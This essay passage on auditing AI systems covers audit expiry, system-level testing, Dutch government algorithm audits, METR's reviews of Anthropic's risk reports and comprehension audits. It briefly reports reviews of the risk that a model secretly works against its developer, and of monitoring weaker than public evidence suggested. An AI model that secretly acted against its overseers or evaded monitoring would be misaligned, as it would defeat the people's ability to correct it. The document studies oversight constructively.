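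Brundage and colleagues use the term *configuration drift* for changes around a model that make an audit out of date. The lender's marketing team made such a change when it edited the chatbot's prompt. A developer might also make one by relaxing a filter, adding a search tool or sending some users to a different model.

Safe components can also form an unsafe system. Suppose the lender's chatbot answers general questions well, and a separate tool shows loan balances only to logged-in staff. To save customers a phone call, the lender connects the chatbot to the tool through a staff login. A customer who types a neighbour's name can now see what the neighbour owes. An auditor who tested the chatbot and the tool separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

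Aircraft engineers have long audited how parts work together, on the principle that finding faults in a whole system requires testing the whole system. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for similar audits of AI. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that focused on the connections between components, systems and surroundings. About two-thirds of these proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one.

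The review's searches ended in November 2024, so it leaves out two years in which companies have connected AI models to many more tools. It also counts publications, so it misses much auditing that is done under contract and never made public. The finding still fits earlier research that Davis and colleagues cite, in which 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system.

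Even aviation's system-level audits don't catch everything. One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Davis and colleagues point to control software that Boeing updated without adequate review and to pilots who had no training for the errors it could cause. The pilots were part of the system, as the loan officer is part of the lender's.

#### Conditions and expiry dates

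Because systems change, Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. An opinion on the lender's loan model might apply "to the March version, for online applications, until a new version is installed or until March next year". That opinion would have expired in June, when the supplier replaced the model, and the board would have known that it no longer had a valid audit opinion.

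An expiry date alone isn't enough, because a system can change before its audit expires. If a system has a 5% chance of an important change each week, the chance that it goes six months without one is only about 26%. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend checking different things on different schedules. Auditors could examine an organisation's management once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor settings constantly.

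Deciding which changes should invalidate an audit is difficult. If every prompt edit invalidates it, the lender will never have a valid audit, but if only a new model does, marketing can completely change the chatbot's behaviour without triggering a review. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold. The lender could partly settle this by re-running a fixed set of 200 questions after each edit and calling the auditor if more than a few answers change in substance.

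### What closer examinations have found

The Netherlands Court of Audit relied on organisations' own answers for its 2024 survey of AI systems, but it had examined a few algorithms more closely two years earlier. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Court chose nine algorithms in use at nine organisations and assessed each against basic requirements it had developed in consultation with government bodies. Three of the nine met all the requirements.

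The auditors found that six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when incidents are likely. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that judges the quality of passport photographs and could not verify for itself that the judgments were correct. All nine organisations might well have sincerely answered yes to a survey question such as "Do you control access to the system?"

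The auditors chose algorithms with a high risk and a large effect on people, so the failure rate of six out of nine isn't an estimate for the whole government. Most of the failures were missing checks rather than proven harm. For example, the police system may treat neighbourhoods fairly, but the police had no way of knowing whether it did.

The auditors also cleared some important systems, including one that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive. The minister responsible for digital government acted on the findings immediately. But the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service worrying, and had to ask another minister to make them address the risks.

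#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models several times in 2026, with varying access to internal information. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the survey's small sample and question framing.

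METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A board told only that METR agreed would miss the most useful finding, that the company's own case for its safety was inadequate.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers several dangers, including the possibility that a model secretly works against the company's wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their desk review, which they called "relatively lightweight", relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication but made no redactions.

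On balance, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They learned this without running any tests, so a desk review can be worthwhile if the reviewers can read the unflattering records.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

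Access to private information again gave a more precise answer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's statement on how much AI was speeding up its research. Publicly, the company said that AI was doing so, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

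In METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's examination of Anthropic, which involved eleven weeks of interviews and internal data, resembles AAL-2 more than AAL-1. But Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers know this because METR had kept the right to disclose it.

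Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR is too close to AI companies, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The cancelled check supports the point about authority. Yet METR has published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed, and the request for transcripts led the company to find an incident it had missed. METR's work looks like a real examination, which is better than theatre, but METR has much weaker powers than a bank supervisor.

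#### Testing whether people understand their systems

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. An auditor who interviews the engineers may therefore be questioning people who never read the code they approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing for this directly.

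Under one scheme, an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and meets the people responsible for it. They have to explain, without help from AI, how the work is designed, how it behaves and how they checked it. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does if nobody in the industry could. No one person needs to know everything, but together the team must cover all the key aspects.

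The auditor grades the answers. If the team fails, it stops developing that work and any release that depends on it until it has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything. By contrast, according to Bodkin and colleagues, a certifier under ISO/IEC 42001 checks that management processes exist but not whether staff understand what they build. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under that standard.

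Asking staff questions is usually the weakest audit procedure because their answers may be wrong. When the auditor is testing what staff understand, though, a wrong answer is a finding. At the lender, an auditor could have asked the team in July what had changed in the June version of the loan model and learnt in five minutes that nobody knew.

Comprehension audits are still only a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues show that reviewers on leading open-source AI projects leave fewer comments per line as the volume of code grows, but this might partly reflect cleaner code. They also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked automated advice more carefully. Neither result shows that comprehension audits would lead a company to release fewer faulty models. A team can also explain a bad design fluently, so these audits would have to be used alongside tests of the system.

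#### Evidence from workplace inspections

The best evidence that inspections can reduce harm comes from workplace safety. California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in hazardous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator could have chosen but didn't.

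Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, with a plausible range of about 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. Because the regulator chose the workplaces at random, the difference is unlikely to come from careful employers inviting inspectors in.

Inspectors in these workplaces could see an unguarded saw and penalise the employer for it. The study compared such visits with no visit, so it can't separate the effect of the inspection itself from the effect of the penalties, or show how much a review of safety manuals would have achieved. Injuries are also easier to notice than unfair loan decisions. The study is still evidence against the claim that inspection is always an empty ritual and the assumption that it must reduce employment.

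### Cost, confidentiality and small firms

The time a rigorous examination takes is a serious objection to it, and for some purposes a surface review is a better use of that time. Suppose the lender's auditor needs half a day to read a system's file and five days to test a system. In 30 working days, the auditor can read the files of all 60 registered systems or test six of them. If a fifth of the systems are faulty, half of the faults are visible in the records and the auditor notices 90% of those, the auditor will find about five faults by reading and about one by testing.

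That result depends on what share of the faults appears in the files. If it is less than a tenth, testing six systems finds more faults than reading all 60 files. The lender doesn't know that share and can't learn it by reading more files. A sensible auditor might therefore read most of the files, test two or three systems chosen at random and compare those systems with their files. If the version numbers and settings in the files are wrong, the lender should spend less on reading and more on testing.

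The auditor can also match the procedure to the possible harm. For a tool that suggests subject lines for emails, asking is enough. For the loan model, the auditor can re-run a test on a few thousand old applications. This would cost far less than the $300,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-1 audit of an advanced model, because the lender already has the applications and knows who repaid.

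Confidentiality is harder to deal with. A developer has good reasons not to publish its training methods, and Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". But other industries let outsiders see secrets under strict conditions. When one company considers buying another, a separate team may study the target's confidential files in a closed environment and pass on only its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, including work on the developer's premises and on monitored computers.

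OpenMined, which makes privacy tools, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on a sealed software environment in which an evaluator can run tests while both sides keep their secrets. This should prevent the company from seeing the test questions and training its model to pass them. The three organizations have so far tried the environment only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

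These arrangements protect secrets, but they don't let the public check the auditor's reasoning. After METR's November assessment, readers had to take its interpretation largely on trust. A company can reduce this problem by giving the full report to its board and the regulator. The auditor can also state which conclusions depend on hidden evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

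Small firms have fewer secrets to protect but less money and expertise. The DRCF warned that the benefits of new audit requirements must be proportionate to their cost to businesses. Firms that use the same model could share the cost of auditing it. If 300 lenders split a $300,000 audit of a loan model, each would pay $1,000. Each lender would still have to test the model with its own cut-off score and customers. Otherwise, it would make an abstraction error by treating the supplier's audit as an audit of its own lending.

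Standard materials would also save small firms from designing their own process. Kim and colleagues have published interview questions for everyone from managers to the people a system affects, a scale for rating each stage of the work, and a report template. They tried these on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The materials revealed problems specific to each system. The test was small and run by the method's own designers, who call for larger and longer trials.

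A firm with ten employees may be unable to afford an outside audit, but it can re-run a supplier's test on 100 of its own past cases, keep the results and tell customers that no outsider has checked the system. That would give customers less assurance than an audit but a more accurate idea of what they are relying on.

### Questions to ask of an audit report

To judge how an auditor worked, a reader can think of one serious fault, such as a loan model that rejects older people at twice the rate of younger ones, and look in the report for the step that would have revealed it. If there isn't one, the clean result is no evidence about that fault. The report's length and polish are poor guides. The answers below are examples for the lender's loan model, and a reader who can't find an answer in the report can ask the auditor.

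| Question | Answer that suggests a surface examination | Answer that suggests a rigorous one |
|---|---|---|
| How did the auditor find out which systems exist? | From the client's register | From the register, a year of invoices and the network logs |
| Which version did the auditor examine? | The report gives only the product's name | The June version, which the auditor confirmed was running |
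| What did the auditor do to reach each conclusion? | "Reviewed documents and held discussions with management" | Re-ran the bias test on 2,000 past applications |
| Who chose the samples? | The client supplied examples | The auditor chose at random from a full list |
| Does the opinion cover a date or a period? | The controls were suitably designed on March 31 | The auditor tested cases from every month of the year |
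| What would have counted as a failure? | Results were "as expected" | The auditor set a limit before testing and reports the results against it |
| Did the auditor test the parts together? | The auditor tested the model alone | The auditor followed applications from the online form to the loan officer's decision |
| What did the auditor ask for and not get? | The report doesn't mention it | The supplier refused access to its training data, so the auditor gives no opinion on that |
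| When does the conclusion stop applying? | The report gives no date or conditions | When the supplier changes the model or the lender changes the cut-off score, and in any case after a year |
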